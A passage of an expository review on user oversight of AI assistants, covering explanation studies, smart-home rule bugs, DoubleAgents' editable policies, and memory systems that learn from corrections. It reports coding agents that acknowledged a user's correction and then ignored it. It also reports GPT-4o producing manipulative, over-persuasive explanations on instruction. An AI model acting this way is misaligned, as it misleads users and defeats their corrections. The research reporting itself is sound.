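A is the share of right proposals the user accepts, and C is the share of wrong ones the user corrects. Someone who approves everything has A = 100% and C = 0. Their accuracy is therefore q, the share of proposals that are right, which looks impressive when the assistant is good.

Explanations can raise this accuracy and still leave the user worse off. Suppose Dana's assistant proposes the right booking 95% of the time. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the right bookings and catches 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she finds every proposal more convincing, so she accepts 90% of the right bookings and catches only 20% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises from 78% to 86.5%. But if rejecting a right booking costs her $5 in time and accepting a wrong one costs $300, her average loss per booking also rises, from $9.95 to about $12.50.

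Experiments suggest this is a real risk. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

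Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and the explanations seem to have weakened that ability. About 30% of people who saw only a prediction did better than the model, compared with 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

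Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their minds each time. After they saw the AI's answer, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed (3.66 to 3.61). After they saw the explanation, confidence rose to 3.81, but accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

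A second study gave 100 people similar puzzles, with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. People who also read a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of the right answers and corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones. For people who instead saw the AI's estimated probability for each possible answer, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. These differences are only suggestive, because they were not statistically significant and the two groups saw answers from different AI systems. The four groups with AI help averaged between 53.5% and 60.5% accuracy, so none did much better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

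Explanations did much better in the third study, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. ChatGPT-5 supplied answers, and Cohen and colleagues again chose the questions so that 60% of ChatGPT-5's answers were right.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
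| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Only the group that read them did better than the AI, which answered 60% correctly. Even so, this group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

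The contrast probably arises because readers can check an argument about a text against the text itself, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check. If so, explanations should help Dana most when they make claims she can judge. She knows better than anyone whether she "always takes the cheapest flight", including on holiday, but she can't judge "this is the cheapest fare, counting bags" without seeing the sums.

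Showing sources is one way to let users check a claim. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations with links to evidence have reduced overreliance in some studies, but few people opened the links.

Disclosing an assistant's possible flaws may also help users judge how far to trust it. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024), 160 people estimated the calories in pictures of food, choosing for each picture whether to rely on themselves or on an AI agent. Trust counted as appropriate when a person's belief about the agent's trustworthiness matched how well it actually did. Explanations that disclosed possible biases in the data or algorithm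 led to appropriate trust more often than explanations of how the agent had reached its decision. Yet CALO's users had the second kind in mind when they asked for transparency.

People's feelings of trust grew and recovered best with a third kind of explanation, in which the agent was honest about its abilities and confidence. So the explanation people find most reassuring may not help them most. Similarly, *Is That Clear?* notes that prompts that make people stop and think before accepting advice can reduce overreliance, even though users rate them less favorably. A designer who relied on interviews like those with CALO's users could easily leave out such prompts.

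In all these experiments, people judged an answer, but an assistant also acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is closer to Dana's situation. In this study, 248 people worked with language-model agents on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage.

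Users who took part could repair poor plans and fix errors during execution, which improved the results. But their trust didn't become more accurate, and He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled them. They also found the work more demanding, felt less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse. A plan shows what the agent is about to do, so users can intervene before a purchase, which an explanation afterward doesn't allow, but the plan can still omit details such as a layover.

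### When the model writes its own explanation

ICEE and a language model can give similar-looking answers, but they produce them differently. ICEE mentions a missing signature because the database contains an unmet condition. If someone signs the form, the entry changes and so does the answer. When Dana asks a language model why it chose the 5 a.m. flight, the model writes new text. That text may be right, and it may cite a real note from her memory file. But nothing in the process guarantees that the note determined the choice; the model may have picked the flight because it was at the top of the page.

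An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually influenced the action. Marusich and colleagues prepared materials that show how loosely a model's explanation can be tied to its decision. They gave GPT-4o the same cases three times and changed only the final instruction, which set how persuasive the explanation should be. The prediction stayed the same across all three versions for 56 of the 58 people in the income set and 55 of the 58 students. The wording became more persuasive, and in the extreme version it included exaggerated and manipulative language. The force of an explanation therefore reflected the instruction and was very little guide to the strength of the evidence.

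The instructions also told the model to give its prediction first and then explain it. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the explanation could not have influenced the prediction. If the model is asked to reason before it chooses, the reasoning can affect the choice, though the written reasoning may still leave out something that mattered. None of this shows that GPT-4o's explanations were false, and the study didn't test whether they were.

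The software around a language-model assistant can also keep a trace, recording which notes the model received, which pages it opened, what prices appeared there and which button it pressed. For the Lisbon booking, this log would show that "always the cheapest flight" was among the notes and that the nine-hour layover was on the page. If the model's explanation included a comparison of fares with bags, the log would show whether it had looked up the baggage fees. But the log covers only what went into the model and what came out. It can't record which conditions led to each step, as SPARK's trace did, because SPARK worked by checking explicit conditions and a language model has no such list.

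Dana, or a tool working for her, could find the missing part by experiment. She could delete the note about cheap flights, change nothing else, and run the request again without buying anything. If the assistant now picks the nonstop flight, the note made the difference. If it still picks the 5 a.m. flight, either the note wasn't the reason or something else was enough to produce the same choice. A model's choices can vary from run to run, so she would need to run each version several times.

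McGuinness and colleagues describe a 1994 system by Johnson that explained a software agent's actions. It reconstructed the situation in which the agent had made a decision, then changed details hypothetically to find out which ones were critical. Explaining a purchase this way requires a saved copy of the notes and web pages as they were at the time, because fares change within hours and a rerun with today's prices would not explain the original decision.

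## Home automation and DoubleAgents: rules that users write and edit

CALO's users needed explanations partly because they hadn't written the procedures it followed. In home automation, millions of ordinary people have written their own rules for their devices and online accounts, and researchers have studied the mistakes in those rules for more than a decade.

Most of the rules have the form "if this, then that", which gave the service IFTTT its name. The user chooses a trigger, such as "it begins to rain", and an action, such as "close the window". The software performs the action whenever the trigger occurs. It doesn't infer anyone's tastes or use a language model to weigh one rule against another, so Dana's whole policy is a list of rules that she could print out.

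### A heater that stays on

Suppose Dana wants the heating off in winter unless it is cold outside. She writes, "If it is below 40°F outside, set the thermostat to 72°F." At 5 a.m. the temperature falls from 41°F to 39°F and the heating comes on. By 10 a.m. it is 45°F. Dana expects the heating to go off, but she has no rule for when the temperature rises, so the thermostat stays at 72°F. If she has left on a trip, the apartment will be heated until she gets back.

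Dana has confused an event with a state. An event happens at one moment, such as the temperature dropping below 40°F, while a state lasts, such as the temperature being below 40°F. The software reacted once, when the temperature dropped, but Dana assumed that the heating would stay on only while it was cold. Some actions, like brewing coffee, end by themselves, but a thermostat keeps its setting until something changes it. Dana needs another rule that turns the heating off when the temperature rises above 40°F.

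In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak gave 42 people almost the same task in an interface that resembled IFTTT. Thirty-three wrote only the rule that turns the heating on, and six others also wrote one to turn it off.

The wording of the trigger seems to cause some of the confusion. When a rule set the thermostat to 75°F "if it is snowing", 15 of the 42 expected the heating to turn off by itself once the snow stopped. Only three expected lights that came on at 6 p.m. to turn off by themselves. In a short English if-then sentence, "if it is snowing" can mean either "when it starts to snow" or "for as long as it snows".

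People also combined events that would almost never coincide. Huang and Cakmak asked participants to write a rule that sends an email on days when the user gets to work by nine. Half began theirs with "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which would send no email if the user arrived at 8:50.

The same mistake matters more at a front door. Twenty-nine of the 42 would have let in visitors due at three with a rule that unlocks the door for ten seconds if the bell rings and the time is 3:00 p.m. Guests who ring at 2:58 would stay outside. Changing the time to "between 2:30 and 3:30" would let them in, but it would also unlock the door for anyone else who rings in that hour.

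In a separate study by Huang and Cakmak, 60 people only had to read rules and predict what the rules would do, and they disagreed in similar ways. So writing rules doesn't seem to correct the misunderstanding. However, most participants in both studies had never heard of IFTTT, and they were working on situations the researchers had made up. People may take more care with rules for their own homes.

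*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) covers a wider range of mistakes, describing ten classes of bug that involve timing, control flow (which steps run, and in what order) and mistaken expectations. In an online study, 153 people predicted what ready-made rules would do, half of which contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, people found the outcome harder to predict when the bug was present. This makes reading a less reliable way to inspect a policy, because the rules that need correcting tend to be the ones people have more trouble predicting.

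Better wording helps somewhat. Huang and Cakmak suggested introducing events with "when" and states with "while" or "as long as". Zancanaro et al. (2022) observed that "when" and "while" help people tell events from states. They also found some evidence that explaining how the software evaluates rules helps people spot unsuitable ones.

The confusion persists, however. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) examines faulty rules from online threads where users of the Home Assistant platform asked for help. Some users had mixed up an instruction that waits for a trigger to fire with one that waits for a condition to be true.

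### Who else can set off a rule

A rule can do exactly what its author intended and still be dangerous. Suppose Dana has a rule that opens her window whenever the apartment gets too hot. A burglar who can reach an outside fuse box could switch off the air conditioning, wait for the rooms to warm up, and climb in. Dana could reread her rule many times without noticing this, because nothing in it shows that someone else can raise the temperature.

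*Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) estimates how common such risks are among 19,323 rules that IFTTT users had published. The researchers labeled each trigger and action according to who could cause it and who could find out about it. A rule violated secrecy if it passed information to a wider audience, for example by posting every new phone photo publicly. It violated integrity if it gave less trusted people influence over an action, as Dana's window rule does. They classed 49.9% of the rules as potentially unsafe. For 37.0%, the violation was definite, meaning it didn't depend on details such as who could open a shared folder.

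These figures overstate the danger to actual users. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues collected 732 rules from 28 people who had installed them. A similar automatic check flagged about 57% of the rules. But after examining what each rule did and in what context, the researchers judged that just over 3% of all the rules could leak information harmfully and 8.6% posed serious integrity risks. The participants were mostly unconcerned about such harms, even after the researchers explained them.

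The smaller numbers are more believable, but they aren't negligible. Each participant had about 26 rules, so 8.6% is roughly two per person. Cobb and colleagues also found that many rules monitored family, friends or neighbors, a risk the automatic check had missed. These people might not know they were being monitored and had no chance to read the rules.

### Rules in combination

Most users have more than one rule, and one rule can trigger another. In an example from Surbatovich and colleagues, one rule saves a photo to an album on the user's phone whenever the user is tagged in it on Facebook, and another rule posts every new photo in that album publicly on Flickr. Together, they let anyone who can tag the user on Facebook publish a picture on the user's Flickr account. When the researchers drew random sets of 30 published rules, weighted toward popular ones, the sets contained an average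 of 1.2 such chains. More than half of the chains included an unsafe rule.

Two rules can also contradict each other. If one locks a door and another unlocks it in response to the same trigger, the user may believe the door is locked when it isn't. Each rule looks fine on its own, and the user may have written them months apart. According to *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015), even experienced programmers find sets of trigger-action rules hard to reason about, because the rules are independent and have no overall structure.

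One remedy is to let users state the result they want and have software work out the rules. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *AutoTap* (2019), built a system that does this. Its users specify properties, which are statements that should hold at all times, such as "the window should always be closed while it is raining". In the notation of temporal logic, this is

G(raining → window closed)

where G means "at all times" and the arrow means "implies".

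AutoTap models the home as a set of states and events as changes from one state to another. If a window can be open or closed and the weather can be rainy or dry, there are four states, and the property forbids one of them, rain with the window open. The home can reach that state if rain begins while the window is open, or if someone opens the window while it is raining. AutoTap can't prevent either event, so it writes a rule for each that closes the window. The obvious rule, "If it begins to rain, close the window", handles only the first case.

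For a whole home, AutoTap builds a graph of every sequence of events that would break the property, finds the links it has to cut, and looks for rules that cut them. The rules must not disable anything that was already acceptable. For example, keeping the window shut all year would satisfy the property, but Dana would not want that.

Zhang, He and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices to each write ten properties they wanted. Nearly all the properties fitted one of seven templates, such as "The stove should always be off if no one is home." The researchers then gave 78 people seven of 14 tasks each, randomly assigning each person to use either AutoTap's interface or an ordinary rule editor. On all 14 tasks, a larger share of people got the answer right with AutoTap's interface than with the rule editor. AutoTap then produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct properties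 it received.

This is the best evidence that ordinary people can write a dependable policy if a program does the part they find hard, but they still have to state the right property. In a survey of 447 people recruited through the website Prolific, over 90% wrote an appropriate policy for some scenarios, but nobody did for others. The participants also didn't always object to the patterns that checking tools flag as errors.

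Properties can conflict as well. Suppose Dana adds that the kitchen window should always be open while the stove is on. On a rainy evening, the only way to satisfy both properties is to turn off the stove. A program can detect this conflict in advance because each property has one exact meaning.

### Rules in plain language

A language model can accept a rule like "don't pester people who are busy" as written, while IFTTT's menus have no option for it. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that organizes seminar series by email, following policies that its user can read, add, edit or delete in an on-screen panel. Organizing a seminar is delicate because the speakers are doing the organizer a favor. Some don't reply for weeks, and the organizer can't take back a rude reminder once it is sent.

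Long and colleagues illustrate DoubleAgents with Lee, a PhD student who has to match four speakers with four dates. The assistant starts with six policies that the researchers wrote, including following up every two workdays if a speaker hasn't answered, stopping after three unanswered emails, and favoring faculty over students when assigning dates.

At each step, a language model summarizes the state of the task, including which dates are still open and when the assistant last wrote to each speaker. The model then receives this summary with the numbered list of policies and returns the numbers of the policies that apply. On the first day, before Lee has contacted anyone, the model selects the policy of asking every speaker about every date. The panel highlights that policy, and the assistant proposes a plan with a rationale of about 40 words. Lee can approve the plan, edit it or ask for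 another. He then reviews the individual actions and email drafts in the same way.

The assistant stops when a speaker's reply falls outside the policies. In the example, Professor Tran asks to give her talk over Zoom. A separate check compares her message with the policies, finds none that mentions remote talks, and prompts Lee for a decision. He types, "Zoom is allowed." The assistant answers Tran and adds a policy that speakers may use Zoom if they ask, so it won't need to check with Lee if another speaker makes the same request.

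Unlike the act-or-ask rule, this check doesn't weigh the consequences of acting against those of asking. The assistant asks because its instructions don't cover the case, however trivial or serious it is. Lee's answer then prevents a series of later questions, which makes the interruption more worthwhile.

It also makes over-generalization easy. Lee was answering one professor about one talk, but the new policy also covers a student who works down the hall, whom he might want to come in person. In another example from Long and colleagues, the user turns down Zoom because the audience may be large, and the resulting policy is that remote talks are not preferred. The policy omits the reason, which would have limited it to large audiences. Lee can at least see the new policy in the panel and add the missing condition.

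DoubleAgents also learns from the user's edits to plans and emails without turning them into policies, so the panel doesn't show everything that influences the system's behavior.

### How well DoubleAgents worked

Long and colleagues tested the selection of policies on 30 situations from their user study. They compared the model's selections with the policies that users had approved, using a score called F1. This combines precision P, the share of selected policies that are right, with recall R, the share of right policies that the model selects:

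F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If two policies apply and the model selects both plus a wrong one, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. If it selects only one of the two plus a wrong one, F1 is 0.50. With the progress summary, the model averaged an F1 of 0.70. Without it, the model scored between 0.11 and 0.27, so a mistake in the summary could easily lead it to the wrong policies.

A score of 0.70 is well short of dependable, and the test may have been lenient. Users approved selections that the system had already highlighted, so they could have overlooked a policy it had left out. The test also used o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, while the working system planned with o3.

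The check for uncovered cases did better. GPT-4o correctly classified 93% of 100 test messages when its instructions included worked examples and the current policies, 88% with examples but no policies, and 79% with neither. However, the messages were variations on only 20 situations, and half of them called for the user's attention, probably a much higher share than in a real inbox. The overall figure also doesn't separate needless questions from missed problems, which are much worse for Lee.

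In the user study, ten people each organized a seminar with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, their self-rated comfort with delegating rose from about 5 to 6.5 for planning tasks and from about 5.7 to 6.8 for letting the assistant draft emails. Their comfort with letting it also send the emails started near 3 and reached only 4.3. Between the two days, participants' reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75, and the effort they reported fell from 3.20 to 1.88, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

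Participants did not become more comfortable letting the assistant send requests for clarification on its own. One pointed out that the plan and policies usually don't cover these emails. The assistant has to notice that something is unclear and work out what to ask, which is hard to write a rule for in advance.

Participants liked the system more as they used it. Long and colleagues measured comfort and not errors, so the results don't show whether reading the policies helped anyone catch a mistake. There was also no comparison group without a policy panel, and all ten participants were aged 21 to 30 and used generative AI daily.

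One participant had skimmed a speaker's reply and thought the matter was settled, until a flag showed that it wasn't. Another trusted the flags enough to start skimming the other features. That saves time if the check works, but it makes the user less likely to notice the cases the check misses.

Two PhD students also used DoubleAgents for three real events, inviting 27 speakers over periods of 4 to 12 days. Both said that explicit, editable policies made them more willing to hand over work, and both kept revising them. They also approved every action before the assistant took it, so the deployments don't show what readable policies would achieve alone, but they are good evidence that readable policies and approval work together in practice.

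### Policies that make sense separately

Lee reads all six policies before he starts and finds them reasonable. However, they make the assistant give up too early on a busy professor who usually answers only after a third reminder, one of the personalities that Long and colleagues gave their simulated speakers. The assistant writes on Tuesday and sends reminders on Thursday and Monday. By Wednesday, it has sent three unanswered emails, so it drops the most sought-after speaker on the list for good, after eight days and one reminder too early. It does this even if the open date is in December.

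DoubleAgents would not flag this case as unusual, because its check flags only situations that no policy covers, and here a policy covers every step. The check's instructions even class unresponsive speakers as routine. The panel would highlight the correct policies throughout, and Lee would have to notice the problem himself when he approved the plan to stop writing.

In other situations, several policies apply and recommend different things. In Long and colleagues' example, Professor Smith eventually replies that he is free on November 7, a date Tran has already confirmed. One policy is to press people for more dates if they offer only a few. The policy of favoring faculty doesn't settle who gets the date, because both are professors. DoubleAgents gives the planning model the policies it has selected without ranking them, so Lee can know every policy and still not know which professor will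 get an email asking for another date.

A home automation rule is less flexible than a plain-language policy, but the software does the same thing every time the rule's conditions hold, so AutoTap can search for every way of violating a property. Nobody can do the same for "don't be pushy", because its effect depends on how a model interprets it each time. A plain-language policy also works only if it is still among the model's instructions when the model acts, and during a long task it may not be.

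DoubleAgents offers rehearsal as a practical substitute for proof. Before the assistant sends any real email, Lee can run it with simulated speakers, and each simulated day takes one or two minutes. He would see it abandon the busy professor within about 15 minutes. One participant in the user study said they had to write policies they hadn't thought of when simulated speakers asked for funding or needed to reschedule.

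Rehearsal finds only the problems that the simulated people raise. In the laboratory study, the researchers wrote those people's personalities, and nobody checked the simulated replies against real ones. In the real deployments, the organizers based the personalities on actual invitees and rehearsed for at least two hours. They still ran into situations they hadn't expected during live use, and one organizer went back to the simulation because "real life is super complex."

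## Learning from corrections: assistants that remember what a user prefers

Lee could see each policy that DoubleAgents added for him and fix it if it was too broad. Other assistants keep their own notes. When the user corrects one, it writes down what it takes the correction to mean and consults that note next time. Users don't have to write rules, but if the assistant misreads a correction, the mistake becomes part of its policy.

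### One changed preference

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a framework that starts with an empty preference memory for each user and fills it from the user's answers and corrections.

For each task, the assistant first searches its memory, a set of short notes in plain language, for the few closest in meaning to the request and the scene. If a note makes clear what the user wants, the assistant acts. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks one question and stores the answer before acting. The user then sees the result and can object. A language model checks whether the reply contains anything personal (a "thank you" doesn't) and, if so, condenses it into a note. If a similar note exists, the model replaces it with a merged version. Otherwise it adds the new note.

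Liang and colleagues score each round t with a 0–1 loss:

L(t) = 1 if a(t) ≠ a*(t), and 0 otherwise

Here a(t) is the action the assistant took, and a*(t) is the best action given what the user really wants at that moment. The assistant should minimize the sum of these losses, which is its total number of mistakes. This measure is simple, but it treats a wrong drink and $1,640 of wrong plane tickets as equally bad.

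In one example, a simulated user called Avery asks for a favorite drink. The choices include herbal tea, coffee and iced tea. The assistant's memory is empty, so it asks which one Avery wants, and Avery chooses herbal tea. In the next round, the assistant finds its note and brings herbal tea without asking. The loss is 0 in both rounds.

Then Avery starts to prefer coffee. The request is the same as before and the note seems to cover it, so the assistant has no reason to ask. It brings herbal tea, for a loss of 1. Avery explains that the preference has changed, the assistant rewrites the note, and in the fourth round it brings coffee. The total loss is 1.

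Liang and colleagues ran the same example with an assistant that could ask questions but couldn't learn from corrections. It brought herbal tea in the last two rounds, and nothing in its design would have made it stop. After its first question, it had recorded a note with high confidence, so it asked no further questions. Dana's assistant failed to ask about Lisbon for the same reason.

The stored note describes herbal tea as Avery's favorite "morning" drink, although Avery didn't mention mornings in that exchange. The word may have come from another task during training. It did no harm here, but Avery would have to read the note to notice it.

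The assistant also has to distinguish a changed preference from an exception. In another example, Kate's favorite drink is Coke, and the assistant brings her one when she is sleepy. She tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. If the assistant took this as a change of taste, it would replace Coke with tea in every situation. PAHF therefore prompts a language model to judge whether the user has changed an earlier preference, and the prompt's instructions classify "I like X when tired" as an addition.

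Liang and colleagues also prove that an assistant needs corrections to cope with preference drift. Suppose a user's preference switches once between two options, at a random point in 100 tasks, and nothing in the requests hints at the switch. The best strategy for an assistant that ignores corrections is to guess that the switch comes halfway through, which leads to 25 mistakes on average. An assistant that updates its memory after its first mistake makes only that one mistake.

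Questions solve a different problem, which is not knowing a preference in the first place. If each question has m possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly, the chance of a mistake after k questions is at most 1/mᵏ. Two questions with three answers each bring it down to 1 in 9 or less. Over T tasks, of which a fraction γ are ambiguous, with at most K changes of preference, the expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

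K + γT / mᵏ

The first term comes from drift and the second from ambiguity. Asking more questions reduces only the ambiguity term. The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that each correction reveals the right action.

### How well the loop worked

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on two sets of tasks. In the household set, a robot in a text-based simulation fetches or stores things for 40 users, whose wishes depend on circumstances such as being drowsy or dehydrated. In the shopping set, the assistant serves 20 users and picks one of three products or none. Many of the products nearly match what the user wants but have one feature the user won't accept.

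All the users were simulated. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both the assistants and the users, but a fixed program judged the purchases and gave feedback on them. The assistants first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the assistants learn again, and tested them a second time. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each version got right.

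| Version | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the household assistant that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Using a stronger model, GPT-4.1, didn't solve this: the questions-only version scored 35.1%, compared with 44.8% without memory. In shopping, however, the questions-only version improved after the change, so having a memory doesn't always hurt an assistant that can't learn from corrections.

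Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final household score by only half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Questions helped mainly at the start, when the assistant had no information about the user and would otherwise have had to guess. Without them, it brought Avery coffee in the first round because many people like coffee. Learning by guessing does little harm with drinks, but it could waste a user's money on non-refundable tickets.

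The simulated drift was unusually severe. In the household set, the researchers reversed each user's whole set of preferences, so that someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, and someone who had wanted things on high shelves now wanted them on low ones. Dana's back injury changed only one preference. Such a change would hurt an assistant's performance less, but the assistant would also have fewer chances to detect it.

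The simulated users were also more helpful than most people, because they objected when the assistant was wrong and said plainly what they now preferred. A real Avery might drink the herbal tea without comment, and the assistant would leave its note unchanged. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

### From one complaint to a general rule

Avery's correction was easy to interpret because it named both the old drink and the new one. Complaints are often vaguer, and a language model has to infer the rest. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant sends the text message "Please get on venmo" (Venmo is a payment app). The user complains that the assistant didn't sign the message with their first name, then adds, "I don't want it done that way."

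A language model receives the task, the assistant's actions and the user's complaint, with instructions to state a general preference in exactly one sentence. It writes, "Text messages should be signed with your first name."

The rule applies a complaint about one message to every message the assistant will send. In this test the rule was right, because the researchers had defined a user who wanted a signature on all texts. But someone who signs only messages about money, and not texts to a spouse, could have made the same complaint. One complaint isn't enough to tell these two users apart, just as four meetings weren't enough for a Friday's decision tree to learn when to cancel. Instructing the model to write a general preference, without having it specify where the preference applies, makes over-generalization even more likely.

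A model can also add requirements the user never asked for. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a user complains about a missing signature, and the model turns this into a requirement to use the full name and a separate rule about politeness.

Some complaints don't contain enough information for any model to learn from. In another experiment, Gan and colleagues defined a user with five preferences and let several kinds of memory learn from 24 tasks. A program generated the user's complaints, and for two of the preferences it named the fault but not the remedy. For example, it complained that a payment note lacked a category tag but didn't specify that the tag should be "[personal]".

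An assistant with no memory violated 88.1% of the preferences that applied, and one that was given all five preferences in clear language violated 7.1%. The two best learning methods ended at about 48%, with most of their improvement in the first six tasks. Two details missing from the corrections could account for much of that 48%. If all five preferences applied equally often, an assistant that never guessed those details would violate at least 40%. An assistant has a much better chance of following a preference when the user's correction says what to do as well as what was wrong.

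### More notes, then more mistakes

Gan and colleagues also tested what happens as notes accumulate. They collected notes that a model had written from complaints about eight preferences, such as starting texts with a greeting and making payments private. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, between 0 and 150 of these notes and measured how often it violated the preferences.

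With no notes, the assistant violated about 77% of the preferences. This fell to 20% with ten notes, but rose to 25–27% with 20 to 150 notes. Every note concerned one of the eight preferences, so irrelevant material can't explain the rise. The pattern also held when the researchers left out two of the preferences, including one for very short texts that could conflict with what a task required.

Their explanation is that a longer memory covers more preferences but has less evidence for each note. Suppose a user has d preferences and gives n pieces of feedback, each correct with probability ½ + γ. (This γ is unrelated to the one in PAHF.) If the assistant divides the feedback evenly among L notes, its average rate of violations is at most

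max(d − L, 0) / d + L × exp(−2γ² × ⌊n/L⌋)

The first term is the share of preferences with no note. The second term limits the harm from wrong notes, and ⌊n/L⌋ is the number of pieces of feedback per note, rounded down. With eight preferences and 160 pieces of feedback, each 90% reliable, the overall limit is 50% for four notes, about 1% for eight and 65% for sixteen.

This is a good reason to require more evidence before adding a note, but it may not explain the experiment. The researchers drew the notes from a fixed pool, and the longer lists repeated or rephrased existing notes rather than spreading the same feedback more thinly. The model may have followed each instruction less reliably when it had 150 to read. The rise was small compared with the initial improvement, so a user with a long list of notes is still far better off than one with none.

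For some preferences, a written note isn't enough, however long it is. Gan and colleagues told the assistant to end each payment note with the total the user had paid that person so far. Even with a clear instruction, the assistant got the total wrong 44% of the time. The errors disappeared when ordinary software kept the running total and filled it in. But a plain instruction was enough to make the assistant sign every text message. Dana's preference for the "cheapest flight, counting bags" is more like the running total, so she may need an assistant that calculates the fare with a program.

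### Does a correction carry over?

An assistant can store a correction accurately and still not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *TellOnce*, using about two months of one real user's work with coding agents (assistants that write and edit software). They found 142 cases where the agent had gone against one of the user's corrections. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. The task descriptions didn't mention the user's preferences, so the agent could get them only from memory.

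The table shows how many of the checks six models passed on average. Mem0 is a widely used memory system that stores past conversations and retrieves the parts that seem relevant.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
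| The relevant rules, with checks on the result | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents still violated 57.5% of the preferences. Even agents that received exactly the relevant rules violated almost half of them, so finding the right rule wasn't the main obstacle. Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan, then finished the task without following it. Others treated the correction as less important than finishing the task.

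TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues built in response, turns corrections into rules and, where possible, tests. A language model first checks whether the user meant the correction to last. It then records the requested behavior, where it applies, and any conditions or exceptions, using only what the user said. If the scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive. This is more cautious than the method that turned one unsigned text into a rule for all texts.

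Next, the system writes a check for the rule, along with examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate call to a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended answers. The check becomes active only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. During later tasks, the check can block an action or send the work back for revision. The user's current instructions take precedence over any stored rule.

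In the main test, Zhou and colleagues had three simulated users correct the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. On travel planning with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agents without memory violated a preference in 56.2% of their answers. The rate fell to 47.5% with Mem0, 15.6% with PGMem (the strongest competing system) and 12.6% with TellOnce. TellOnce's lead was much wider with GPT-5.6 Luna, where its rate was 13.6%, compared with 36.5% for PGMem.

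The checks made little difference to travel planning. When Sol received TellOnce's relevant rules as plain text, it violated a preference in 14.1% of answers, only 1.5 percentage points more than with the whole system. Most of the benefit therefore came from turning the corrections into clear rules with a limited scope. The checks made a bigger difference on ClawArena, a set of tasks in which information changes as the agent works, where they reduced Sol's violation rate from 55.5% to 39.2%.

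A correction often carries over if the assistant stores it well, but this is far from certain. Even with TellOnce, Claude Haiku 4.5 violated a preference in 68.8% of its ClawArena answers. The researchers also didn't test TellOnce over a long period with users who kept changing their minds. A check enforces a stored rule even when the rule is wrong. If TellOnce had recorded "always the cheapest flight" from something Dana once typed, it would have sent the nonstop flight to Lisbon back for revision.

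### Guessing from behavior

Users don't always say what they want, so some assistants try to infer it from what they do. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on the web. Its ten simulated users each had 12 preferences, such as cycling instead of driving, and a language model acted out one browsing session for each preference. An agent then received a new task and had to infer the relevant preference from the old sessions. If the task was to estimate a travel time, for example, the agent had to work out which means of transport the user would want.

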